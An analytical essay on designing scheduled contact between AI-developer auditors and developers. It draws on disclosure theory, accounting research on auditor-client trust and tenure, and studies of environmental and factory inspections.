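A sensible auditor would draw a conclusion from hearing nothing, though the auditor in the reporting rule does not. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a man who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. He can be vague about the number in a box but can't lie, because the buyer will count them. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

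Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold any piece of his data but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Grossman assumed that seller and buyer would never deal with each other again, because that is when a seller has most reason to mislead. If the other assumptions held for AI developers, one meeting with an auditor would be enough and scheduled contact would be pointless. Any case for scheduled contact must therefore rest on the ways those assumptions fail.

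One assumption is that the buyer knows the seller knows what is in the box. An auditor often doesn't know what the developer knows. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explains why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. They can do so because investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast.

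Suppose there are 100 developers whose monitors catch anywhere from 0% to 100% of staged incidents, with every rate equally likely. Only 75 of them have tested their monitors, and the auditor doesn't know which. A developer that has tested its monitor will keep quiet if the monitor scored below about 33%. A third of the 75 scored that low, so 25 developers are hiding results that average about 17%. Another 25 are silent because they have no results, and their monitors would average 50%. The auditor can't tell the two groups apart, so its best estimate for any silent developer is halfway between 17% and 50%, or about 33%. That estimate is better than the true result for a developer that scored 20%, so it gains by staying silent, but a developer that scored 40% gains by telling the auditor.

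The auditor can counter this by asking, "Have you run this test?" A yes or no gives away no secrets and is fairly easy to check against computing records. A developer that says yes but won't show the result is in the same position as the man with the unlabelled box. Even an imperfect check helps. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (Dye, 1998) shows that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. In the monitoring example, if the auditor has an even chance of learning whether a silent developer ran the test, the score below which developers hide their results falls from 33 to about 23.

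Asking such questions routinely helps. An unexpected question reveals to the developer what the auditor suspects, and a refusal to answer it could have many innocent explanations. If every developer gets the same 30 questions every month, a refusal stands out. The questions also have to be worded precisely, or a developer may answer "no" because it ran a slightly different test under a different name.

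Milgrom says his result needs a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". METR sought much the same statement when it asked Anthropic whether it was withholding anything essential, but signing the answer does not verify it. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item he was shown. If a developer picks the best 10 of 40 test results and the lowest of those is 90%, the auditor learns only that the other 30 are at or below 90%. The auditor would learn more by choosing the 10 itself, at random.

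All of this also requires the auditor to stay suspicious of developers that disclose nothing. If it assumed that silent developers had an average score of 50, half of those that had run the test would hide the result, instead of a third. This is in tension with the argument from trust. A developer should be able to trust the auditor to react proportionately to bad news, but not to interpret silence generously.

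### Talk that nobody can check

An auditor can't verify an engineer's opinion that the monitoring is "probably fine" by checking it the way one counts apples. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theory on direct communication into two traditions. One studies verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but not lie. The other, which began with Crawford and Sobel, studies cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without any direct loss and that the listener can't verify.

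*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will report only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a risk can score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the developer wants the auditor's estimate to be 10 points below the true score. If the auditor took exact numbers at face value, the developer would report a true score of 50 as 40. The auditor would learn to add 10, the developer would respond by subtracting 20, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

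A developer that wants the auditor to underestimate its risk can still report that risk honestly in vague terms. Suppose it wants an estimate 10 points below the true risk. If "low" means 0 to 70 and "high" means 70 to 100, the auditor estimates 35 on hearing "low" and 85 on hearing "high". A developer with a true risk of 70 wants an estimate of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. Developers below 70 prefer to say "low" and those above prefer "high", so both words are honest. If losses grow with the square of the error, a bias of 10 points allows at most two honest grades, a bias of 2 allows five, and a bias of 25 or more allows none. According to Sobel and Crawford, communication is generally more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike, at least if they settle on the most informative way of talking. The original proof that such ranges exist contained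 errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired without changing the theorem.

This is a reason to interview individual staff as well as the company's representatives. The head of product may want the auditor's estimate to be 10 points too low, while an engineer on the alert team, who has less to gain from the release, may want it only 2 points too low. The auditor can't verify either opinion, but the engineer's carries more information. An engineer who wants a bigger team might instead want the estimate to be too high, and an auditor who assumes that worried people are neutral will be misled by them.

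Meetings give the auditor a chance to check cheap talk later. If an engineer says in March that the alert backlog will be gone by April, the auditor can look in April. A developer that wants the auditor to keep believing it therefore has something to lose by exaggerating. But this only works while enough of the relationship remains. Suppose *C* is 4 weeks for the concealed problem itself, plus half a week for every month left in a 12-month contract, because a distrusted developer faces slower reviews. Let *q* be 0.35 and *S* be 3. At the start *C* is 10 and *q* × *C* is 3.5, so the developer tells. With nine months left *C* is 8.5 and *q* × *C* is just under 3, so the developer starts to hide things.

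A contract that renews every month unless someone cancels it, so that 12 months always remain, would keep *C* at 10. Passing the auditor's notes to its successor would have a similar effect, since a reputation for dishonesty would then outlast the contract. Both arrangements depend on the auditor being willing to penalize a dishonest developer. An auditor that relies on the developer for fees or access also has a continuing relationship to protect, and may prefer to overlook dishonesty.

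### The incentive not to look

The discussion so far assumes that the developer already has a bad finding and is deciding what to do with it. But a developer can also avoid bad findings by running fewer tests. It may prefer to do so if every bad result delays a release, in which case an auditor that is very good at extracting findings might leave everyone knowing less.

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) gives this worry a formal basis. A sender chooses how much evidence to gather and then whether to pay a third party to certify it. She would like to commit to gathering none. If others can see whether she has gathered evidence, she can stay ignorant without looking suspicious. If they can't, and evidence is not too costly, she is tempted to gather some secretly, hoping for good news, and the receiver benefits from her doing so.

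This counts against asking "Have you run this test?", because the answer reveals whether the developer has tested. In the example with 100 developers, a developer that honestly answers no gets an estimate of 50. One that runs the test and discloses the result also gets 50 on average. If the test costs anything, or if a low score hurts more than a high score helps, the developer is better off not running it. Asking the question gets developers to disclose results they already have, but it may lead them to run fewer tests next year.

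Mandatory disclosure can also change what people attempt. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a manager who decides which projects to try and which of them to put on record. In one example, when everything has to go on record, trying two projects is worth 5 minus a cost *K*, and trying one is worth 4. If *K* lies between 1 and 2, the manager tries both projects when one can stay off the record and only one when neither can. This happens even if the manager's material interests match the organisation's. A safety team might likewise skip an exploratory attack on its own monitor if every embarrassing result went straight to the auditor. (If the project it dropped was a reckless one, the auditor would presumably be pleased.)

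There are several replies to the objection. Suppose a test takes 0.2 weeks and has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw, and that reporting a flaw sets the developer back three weeks, as before. If the developer doesn't test, the auditor has a 35% chance of finding any flaw, which would set the developer back four weeks. That is less than the setback for concealing a flaw, because ignorance is easier to forgive.

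| Situation | Expected cost of testing and telling | Expected cost of not testing | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.1 | 0.3 × 0.35 × 4 = 0.42 | Doesn't test |
| An unrepaired flaw costs the developer 3 weeks | 1.1 | 0.42 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.32 | Tests |
| Leniency cuts the cost of reporting to 0.5 weeks | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.42 | Tests |
| Skipping an agreed test costs 1 week | 1.1 | 0.42 + 1 = 1.42 | Tests |

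The second row is the most natural reply, that developers look for flaws because flaws hurt them. This is persuasive for bugs that crash the product or let a competitor in, but much less so for risks that fall mainly on other people, which are the ones outside auditors exist to check.

Brundage and colleagues favour leniency. They describe safe harbours, which can offer a reduced penalty or immunity to a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Certain serious cases and cases of bad faith would not qualify. Excluding serious cases is understandable, but it weakens a developer's incentive to look for the violations it most fears finding. One compromise would be to reduce the penalty for serious violations without removing it.

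Penalizing developers for skipping tests also makes it useful again to ask them "Have you run this test?", because no is no longer a safe answer. The auditor and developer could agree on a list of tests at one meeting and go through it at the next, with an unexplained no counting at least as heavily as a bad result. That only covers tests somebody has thought of. A list won't include an engineer's hunch that something odd is happening on the night shift, and whether she follows it up probably depends on what happened to the last person who followed up a hunch.

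## What financial auditing shows about trust and familiarity

An engineer is more likely to follow up a hunch, or mention it to an outsider, if she trusts the people who will hear about it. Accounting researchers have spent decades studying trust between auditors and managers, and whether auditors who know a company too well stop checking it. Their work bears on two assumptions in the case for scheduled contact. The first is that contact builds trust, which brings out more information, and the second is that familiarity does not cancel this gain.

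A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts fairly represent its finances. Accountants call the company the "client", although the audit is mainly for investors.

### Putting questions to managers

Suppose a manufacturer's accounts value its unsold stock at $300 million, and a vice-president sees a rival's better product at a trade show. The stock may now be worth less than $300 million, in which case the company has to write it down. An auditor who counts the boxes and reads the invoices won't learn about the rival's product unless someone asks the vice-president.

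*The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone* (Saiewitz, 2014) describes interviews that Trompeter and Wright conducted with 36 auditors. When they find an unexpected figure, 86% said, they first ask the client to explain it. Nearly a third did not mention looking for evidence to support the explanation, and the auditors looked for evidence against it only 28% of the time. A manager who gives a one-sided answer therefore has a good chance of going unchallenged.

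In an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, which Saiewitz also describes, managers were more likely to say they would report a fraud if an auditor asked whether they knew of any. This gives some support for routinely asking catch-all questions, though the experiment recorded intentions, not actions.

### E-mail, voice and video

Saiewitz's own experiment is one of the few to count the facts a client reveals. He ran it for his doctoral dissertation, and Saiewitz and Kida (2017) later reported the same main findings in an article with the same title. The 183 participants were business professionals with an average of almost 12 years' experience, and each played a manager at a company whose inventory might be obsolete. All of them received the same 18 facts. Nine suggested that the inventory had lost value (for example, customers had already ordered a rival product) and nine suggested that it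 hadn't. The instructions said that management wanted to report as much income as possible but also to avoid a bad audit opinion.

A junior auditor then asked about rival products and anything that might reduce the risk. Each participant received the request in a randomly assigned format (e-mail, audio recording or video) and wording (professional or rather careless). They all typed their replies. Coders who didn't know which request a participant had received counted the damaging facts in each reply and subtracted the reassuring ones.

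| Request | Professional wording | Careless wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | −0.07 | −0.78 | −0.45 |
| Audio | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Video | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.14 |

A negative score means the reply leaned towards the company's position. Replies to e-mail leaned that way more than replies to audio or video, which did not differ significantly from each other. The channel explained about 3.5% of the variation in replies, between a small and a medium effect by the usual conventions. Careless wording also produced more one-sided replies, but the evidence is weaker because the result only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

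Participants revealed, on average, only 2.15 of the nine damaging facts. With the total number of facts disclosed held constant, switching from e-mail to audio would add only about half a damaging fact. The manager withheld most of what the auditor needed whichever channel the auditor used, even though no real money or career was at stake.

Saiewitz offers two explanations for the effect of the channel. Defending a position takes mental effort, and a voice or face may distract people from doing it well. People may also cooperate more when they are aware that a person is making the request. If the second explanation were right, people should cooperate more over video than over audio, but there was no sign of that. In a later survey, *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* (2018), clients said they could write an e-mail more carefully to support their company's preferred position.

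If clients are more candid in conversation because they have less time to compose an answer, a meeting may produce candid answers even when the two sides don't trust each other. In that case, a developer could also undo the benefit by asking for all the questions a week ahead. Some questions do need preparation, such as how many alerts there were last month. An auditor could send those in advance and keep the questions about judgement for the meeting.

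The experiment probably understates the effect of a conversation, because the video was recorded and the auditor couldn't ask follow-up questions. It also tested only one request from a stranger, so it can't show whether people disclose more to an auditor after repeated meetings.

### Auditors who avoid asking

A junior auditor in her early twenties may have to question a finance executive twice her age. Bennett and Hatfield (2013) tested whether this discourages auditors from asking questions. The International Federation of Accountants summarizes the experiment in *Research Insights—The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors*. Graduate students who had worked in public accounting for at least one busy season had to resolve discrepancies between a company's records and its customers' accounts. They could question the company's controller, a senior accounting manager played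 by an accounting professional.

When the controller was about as old and experienced as the participants, 83% of them chose to go and ask, compared with 35% when the controller was older and more experienced. Whether the older controller was also intimidating made no difference. When participants could e-mail the older controller instead of meeting face to face, 69% asked. Participants who didn't ask collected less evidence and often wrote up their work vaguely, which made the gap hard for a reviewer to spot.

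So auditors ask more questions by e-mail but get slightly worse answers. A rough calculation suggests that e-mail still brings out more than optional meetings do. If participants in Saiewitz's experiment disclosed the same total in every condition, an e-mail brought out about 1.9 damaging facts and a video about 2.2. Applying Bennett and Hatfield's percentages, e-mail would yield about 1.3 facts per auditor (0.69 × 1.9) and optional meetings about 0.8 (0.35 × 2.2). If the meeting is already scheduled and every auditor asks, the figure is 2.2.

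The two experiments used different people and different tasks, so the exact figures are only a rough guide. But the difference in willingness to ask is so much larger than the difference in the answers that it would still be larger even if the figures were considerably off. This supports scheduled contact for a reason that has little to do with the developer's candour: with a standing appointment, the auditor no longer has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting someone for.

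An auditor can still avoid awkward questions in a meeting. A researcher quoted in the University of San Diego's *Auditor-Client Communications* suggests giving junior auditors question templates. If the template includes a question about who reads the alerts at night, asking it isn't an accusation. IFAC's summary also suggests sending a more experienced colleague along.

### Whether trust brings out more information

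The premise about trust concerns what staff will disclose to an auditor whom they trust, but most of the accounting research measures how much the auditor trusts the client.

Rennie, Kopp and Lemon (2006), in *Exploring Trust and the Auditor-Client Relationship*, a working paper that a journal published in 2010, asked auditors about a real disagreement with a member of a client's management. Auditors trusted the manager more if they had known each other longer, and less if they had often disagreed before. They also trusted managers who communicated openly and showed concern during the dispute. (Oddly, auditors who were more trusting by nature trusted the manager less.)

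The study supports the first half of the premise, that trust grows with contact, at least on the auditor's side. It does not test the second half, that trust leads to disclosure, because it did not measure what managers revealed. The finding about openness may even suggest that disclosure leads to trust. If auditors trust managers who tell them more, disclosure and trust will rise together even if trust causes none of the disclosure.

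*Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients* (Aschauer, Fink and colleagues, 2017) began with interviews of seven auditors and five client managers. One manager said she could raise "touchy issues" in her books because she did not fear that the auditor would use the information against her. Another manager said that trust made an audit deeper and more honest. One auditor said that trust could also be "a strategy to get sensitive information".

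These statements describe the mechanism that scheduled contact would rely on. The manager's explanation also fits the simple reporting rule, because she expects to lose less by disclosing information to an auditor she trusts. But twelve people who agreed to be interviewed about trust are likely to speak well of it, and nobody checked whether the managers who praised openness had been open themselves.

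### Trust and scepticism together

Professional scepticism is an auditor's habit of testing what people say. Under the Canadian auditing standard that Rennie and colleagues quote, auditors should assume neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. So an auditor can trust a manager and still ask for the invoice. It is harder to know whether auditors do this in practice.

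After the interviews, Aschauer and colleagues surveyed auditors in Germany. They telephoned 6,500, and each auditor who took part passed a questionnaire to the first client on an alphabetical list, so that auditors couldn't choose their friendliest client. The analysis covers 233 auditor-client pairs. Auditors rated the client's integrity and goodwill, and clients rated how sceptical the auditor seemed. In a regression with ten other variables, auditors whose trust was one standard deviation higher were rated about a quarter of a standard deviation more sceptical. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that trust and scepticism coexist, and that regulators should not try to prevent trust.

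One weakness is how scepticism was measured. Clients rated six statements, including that the auditor has self-confidence and finds learning exciting. But a confident and curious auditor could still miss a fraud, and clients would find it hard to judge whether the auditor had missed something that they themselves didn't know about.

There is a stranger problem in the numbers. Before any adjustment, the correlation between trust and scepticism was −0.09, and Aschauer and colleagues acknowledge that they had not expected this. One of the other variables was confidence, meaning the auditor's belief that the client is competent:

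| | Raw correlation with scepticism | Coefficient in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's trust in the client | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Auditor's confidence in the client | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The analysis constructed trust and confidence to be uncorrelated, and the remaining variables are only weakly related to either. Putting them all in one regression should therefore hardly change the figures for trust and confidence, yet the two figures nearly swap. The same happens with a second measure of scepticism. It looks as if someone may have swapped the two labels in one of the tables. If the error is in the regression table, the finding is about confidence in the client's competence, and the survey offers no evidence that trust and scepticism rise together. Even then, the raw correlation between trust and scepticism is too small to suggest that trust does much harm.

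In an experiment by King (2002), which Rennie and colleagues describe, students played auditors and managers. The auditors chose less rigorous audits when the managers had cooperated earlier. A developer could exploit this by admitting several small problems before hiding a large one. The effect disappeared when the auditors were under pressure to conform to a group's norms, so it may help to send auditors in teams and have them answer to each other.

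Kerler (2005) found that auditors trusted a client's managers more after a good experience with them, and that higher trust went with lower estimates of the risk of fraud. This may be reasonable. If last year's audit went well because the managers were honest, the auditor has learned something and should worry less. To distinguish learning from complacency, a study would have to compare honest clients with dishonest ones who had behaved equally well so far.

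It may be more dangerous for an auditor to identify with a client, in the sense of coming to see things from its side, than to trust it. Aschauer and colleagues report that Bamber and Iyer (2007) found that auditors who identified with a client were more likely to accept the accounting treatment it preferred, while those who identified strongly with their own profession were less likely to give in. Bamber and Iyer surveyed auditors at the four largest firms, and Svanberg and Öhman (2015) later found that auditors at other firms also deferred more to clients they identified with.

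Admiring the other side's competence is also a risk. *Competence trust, goodwill trust and negotiation power in auditor-client relationships* reports experiments in which auditors were less likely to stand firm in a disagreement if they thought the finance director highly competent. Finance directors behaved the same way towards auditors they thought competent. Believing in the other side's goodwill made no difference. Liking an AI developer's head of safety may therefore put an auditor's judgement at less risk than thinking her the most capable person in the field.

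### Long relationships

If familiarity makes auditors careless, audits should get worse as tenure, the length of the auditor's relationship with the client, increases. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier work, including Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) and Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), as evidence that tenure affects scepticism. In their own survey, the average client had kept the same audit partner for eight years and the same firm for eleven, and neither length was significantly related to scepticism. Aschauer presented this finding to the American Accounting Association (2017) as relevant to mandatory rotation, the rule that a company must change its auditor after a set time.

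The survey found no statistically significant change in partners' scepticism, but its figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 standard deviations over ten years to a rise of nearly 0.4. A large fall is therefore unlikely, though this conclusion relies on the same questionable measure of scepticism.

Tenure studies also have a deeper difficulty. An auditor has to learn of a problem and then insist that the company correct it, and tenure could improve the first while damaging the second. With invented numbers:

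| | Problems the auditor learns of | Share of those it insists on correcting | Problems corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New auditor | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| After ten years | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| New auditor with good notes from the last one | 70% | 80% | 56% |

Between the first two rows, tenure has two large effects that cancel out, so a researcher who sees only the published accounts would conclude that it makes no difference. The argument for scheduled contact depends on the rise from 50% to 80%, and the argument against it depends on the fall from 80% to 50%. A study that reports only the final column can't settle either argument.

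The mix of companies also changes as relationships lengthen. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have bad accounts, and each year a fifth of the remaining bad ones part with their auditor, while the other 80 companies stay. After five years, only about 8% of the surviving relationships involve bad accounts. Companies in long relationships will then have better accounts on average than those in short ones, even if no auditor has learned or forgotten anything.

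Mandatory rotation removes some of this bias because a rule, rather than a dispute, determines when the partner changes. But a new partner usually brings both a fresh perspective and less knowledge of the client, so rotation still changes two things at once. The outgoing partner may also be stricter in the final year because a successor will soon read the files. Researchers would need those files, including what managers told the auditor and what the auditor did about it, to separate the effect of a fresh perspective from that of less knowledge.

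It also matters whether the audit firm changes or only its team. Wilson, McNellis and Latham (2018), in *Audit firm tenure, auditor familiarity, and trust*, distinguish how long a company keeps an audit firm from how long it keeps the same audit team. A company can keep the same firm for 20 years and still meet new auditors every year. A new auditor can learn from good notes what an engineer said last year, but the notes won't make her willing to say more. Even if she had come to trust the previous auditor, she may tell the new one nothing for months, in which case the 70% in the table's last row would be too high.

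A long relationship can also strengthen an auditor's position. *Does Audit Firm Tenure Matter to Audit Committee Members?* reports an experiment with 118 members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. They all considered an accounting dispute, and a randomly chosen half read that the auditor had served for a long time. That half supported the auditor more, largely because they thought a long-serving firm was more reliable. An auditor who can count on such support is freer to be strict, though the experiment didn't test whether auditors actually become stricter.

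### What carries over to AI developers

The findings about asking questions probably carry over best to AI audits, because they depend on ordinary social discomfort rather than on accounting. A young evaluator who has to question a famous researcher is in much the same position as the student facing the older controller. The effect of careless wording may not carry over. In a second experiment by Saiewitz, experienced professionals gave more one-sided answers to a carelessly worded e-mail, but business undergraduates did not notice the carelessness. Engineers who write to each other informally may not mind it either.

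Admiration is probably more dangerous in AI auditing than in financial auditing. A financial auditor knows accounting about as well as the finance director does. But an outside evaluator often believes that the developer's engineers understand their model better than anyone else, and is often right, which makes it difficult to notice when the engineers are wrong.

Financial auditors also have settled standards. Once the vice-president mentions the rival's product, both sides know roughly which rule applies and what kind of adjustment will follow. If an engineer mentions that nobody reads the alerts between midnight and eight, no rule sets how many unread alerts are too many, and she may not realise that the fact matters. Without such a rule, an auditor who has grown fond of the team can also more easily excuse it, so a study that found familiarity harmless under accounting rules would not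 show that it is harmless without them.

The law also requires many companies to have a financial audit and forbids managers from misleading the auditor. Much of the candour in these audits may come from fear of breaking that law rather than from trust. Financial and AI auditors are both in an awkward position, because the company they audit often pays them.

One auditor told Aschauer and colleagues that bending the standards for a friendly client would put more at risk than that client's fees. This argument is persuasive for a firm with 500 clients of similar size, which would lose 0.2% of its income if one left. It is less persuasive for an AI auditor with five such clients, which would lose 20% and may not find another developer to replace the one that left.

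AI auditors could easily copy some habits of financial auditors. Rennie and colleagues found that auditors use deliberate strategies to keep trust from weakening their scepticism. According to Aschauer and colleagues, these include planning the audit beforehand and having colleagues review decisions afterwards. One auditor they interviewed runs extra checks on everything a client says when the client has been unusually open. Before each meeting, an AI auditor could write down what would count as evidence of adequate monitoring, and afterwards give the notes to a colleague who has never met the engineers.

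## What inspections and resident supervisors show

Writing down criteria and showing the notes to a colleague may not protect an auditor who visits every month or works in the developer's offices. Inspectors of factories, power plants and banks make repeat visits, and some are stationed on site, so their record is a test of whether familiarity and advance notice cancel the gains from contact.

More contact between inspectors and a firm can have three results, which studies of inspectors don't always separate. The inspector may find more problems, staff may tell her about more, and the firm may become safer. If an AI developer has nobody reading alerts at night, the auditor might notice the gap in the rota, an engineer might mention it, or the company might hire someone to fill it. Any of these can happen without the others. If the company hires night staff the week before a visit and keeps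 them on, the visit has improved safety even though the auditor has no gap to find and staff have none to report.

### Doubling the number of inspections

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran a field experiment with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, raising it to the minimum the rules prescribed. They also required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random rather than to plants it suspected.

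The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect a plant in the treated group as one in the control group, and more than twice as likely to cite one for breaking pollution standards, according to the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues. But it was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions five times the standard, and compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to visit, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit the ones it expects to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the visits it chooses cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would. That estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it depends on their model of how the regulator and the plants behave. In the working paper,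 they also estimate that the average visit cost plants about half as much in the treated group as in the control group, and they explain that the regulator largely reserves expensive measures for extreme polluters. Many of the extra citations may therefore have given plants little reason to change.

Scheduled contact could have the same problem, because it also spreads an auditor's time evenly over people who mostly have nothing to report. However, a meeting can take much less time than an inspection and may help the auditor decide where to inspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a developer's 100 projects have a serious gap in monitoring, and that a thorough check takes 30 hours and always finds the gap. An auditor with 600 hours can check 20 projects at random and will find two gaps on average. If it first spends an hour talking to each project's team, it has 500 hours left,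 enough for 16 checks. It then needs to find gaps in 12.5% of its checks, rather than 10%, to do as well as before. If the meetings raised its success rate to 30%, it would find about five gaps.

The auditor should still choose some projects at random. Duflo and colleagues found that the Indian regulator had poor information about pollution even though it targeted its inspections, and a regulator that rarely visits plants it believes are clean will rarely learn when it is wrong. Teams at an AI developer would also soon notice if only meetings that interested the auditor led to 30-hour checks, and they would keep anything interesting out of their meetings.

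The experiment measured what inspectors found and what plants emitted, but not what managers told the inspectors. Better evidence on what managers disclose comes from firms that report their own violations.

### Firms that report their own violations

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowers punitive fines for firms that discover a violation themselves, disclose it promptly and correct it. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safe harbours for AI developers.

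The policy has led firms to disclose many violations, but mostly relatively minor ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting duties, such as filing required information, and less likely to concern emissions.

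Firms may be reporting small violations and hiding large ones, just as an AI developer could disclose only problems that would do it little harm. But a firm's staff may also find a missing form more easily than a leak, and the EPA may catch larger violations before the firm can report them. A missing form isn't always trivial, since the regulator may have needed it to discover that emissions were too high. An AI auditor would face the same ambiguity if a developer disclosed 20 late test reports and no failed tests.

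The prospect of an inspection may make firms more forthcoming, as the reporting rule would predict, but the evidence is mixed. In research on hazardous waste facilities in the United States, the facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose. However, another analysis of the Audit Policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the policy. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones did.

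One difficulty is that regulators don't inspect at random. Suppose a plant with 20 violations gets frequent visits and reports four of them, while a plant with four violations gets few visits and reports two. The first plant has disclosed twice as many violations, but only 20% of its total, compared with 50% at the second. A researcher who can't see the undisclosed violations could conclude that visits make firms more candid. The researcher could also make the opposite error if visits scare managers into fixing problems, leaving them less to disclose.

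Disclosure also affects how closely regulators scrutinize a firm afterwards. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that the firm was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. On average this trust was justified, because the firms that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In this case more disclosure went with greater safety, though perhaps only because well-run firms are the ones that report themselves.

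It may not have been justified for every firm. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found effects at facilities with clean records but not at those with poor ones. The hazardous waste research partly contradicts this, finding that facilities with poor records got the larger reduction in future inspections. It suggested that some might be disclosing strategically to keep inspectors away.

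An AI developer could do the same. In the earlier example, the developer admits to the missing night cover when the auditor has a 35% chance of finding out, but hides it when the chance is 20%. If the developer first discloses several minor problems, and the auditor is grateful enough to relax its checks until the chance falls to 20%, the developer will hide the missing night cover.

An auditor can avoid this by being lenient about the problem a developer has disclosed while keeping its other checks just as strict. The EPA's reduced fines are this kind of leniency, whereas fewer inspections relax the other checks. A developer might reasonably complain that it gets no credit for being open, but it could get that credit later, once checks chosen by the auditor had repeatedly found nothing worse than what it had disclosed.

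### When the same inspector returns

Clothing brands and other companies hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers' factories are safe and treat workers lawfully. These checks can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan a few weeks after auditors had certified it. Some of the workers were trapped by locked emergency exits, which violated the standard the factory had been certified as meeting.

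*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) recounts that case and then analyses 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest social auditing companies conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used the same yes-or-no checklist, which included child labour, working hours, wages and blocked fire exits, and the researchers counted the violations. They compared each factory with itself at different times, so a permanently bad factory could not distort the result.

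The way the company staffed its audits also happened to help the study. Managers said they chose auditors based on languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, not on how many violations they expected. This is much closer to random assignment than the EPA's inspections are, though it isn't fully random.

The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with each feature of the audit when the others stayed the same.

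| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| The best-trained team member has taken one more training course | +0.14 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| Unannounced visit | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
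| Factory's second audit, compared with its first | −0.9 |
| Factory's fourth audit, compared with its first | −2.8 |

The first row comes closest to testing the effect of an auditor's familiarity with a site. Returning auditors reported about 4% fewer violations than new ones would have at the same factory, after accounting for the factory's earlier audits. This is a net effect, so if knowing the building and staff helped returning auditors learn more, something else more than offset that gain.

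The effect is small, though, and familiarity may help little in factories, where even a first-time inspector can see a blocked exit. A returning auditor could gain much more at an AI developer, where many of the important facts are in people's heads or in systems that take months to understand. Suppose familiarity made an AI auditor 4% less likely to write up any given problem. The auditor would still write up as many problems as a newcomer if it learned of just over 4% more of them (1 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04), which seems achievable over a year of meetings.

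The study counts violations without measuring their severity, so the missing 0.3 violations could be trivial or as serious as fire hazards. Short and colleagues also could not tell why returning auditors reported fewer violations. Returning auditors may recheck what they wrote about last time and overlook other problems, or they may notice a problem and not report it because they like the manager.

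An inspector may be right to let a violation pass. Bardach and Kagan, as described by Short and colleagues, observed that new government inspectors tend to cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous. But they also found that continuing relationships encourage inspectors to give a firm the benefit of the doubt. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) found that such relationships led to milder penalties.

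It is tempting to conclude that auditors should simply leave after a year, but the same data show the value of experience. Violations rose with the number of years that a team's longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, though by less each year. The published coefficients imply that the count is proportional to

exp(0.07*t* − 0.004*t*²)

where *t* is that number of years. Going from one year to five raises the exponent from 0.066 to 0.25, and the count by about 20%. The curve levels off at about nine years. A five-year veteran who returns to a factory would therefore report about 15% more than a one-year auditor seeing it for the first time (0.96 × 1.20 = 1.15). If these figures are any guide, an auditing organisation should move its experienced people between developers. It would lose by replacing them with beginners. With only a few organisations and a few developers,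 there may not be many places to move them to.

The findings on auditors' gender bear more directly on what people will tell an auditor. Social auditors told the researchers that factories tend to have male managers and mostly female workers. The auditors said the women talk more openly to female auditors, and one added that male managers may find it hard to open up to women. Mixed teams reported the most violations, although their lead over all-female teams was too small to be statistically reliable. The study can't show that conversation caused the difference, since women may also search more thoroughly or be stricter about what they write down. Still, a team auditing an AI developer could sensibly include one person whom the head of research will take seriously and another with whom engineers will talk openly.

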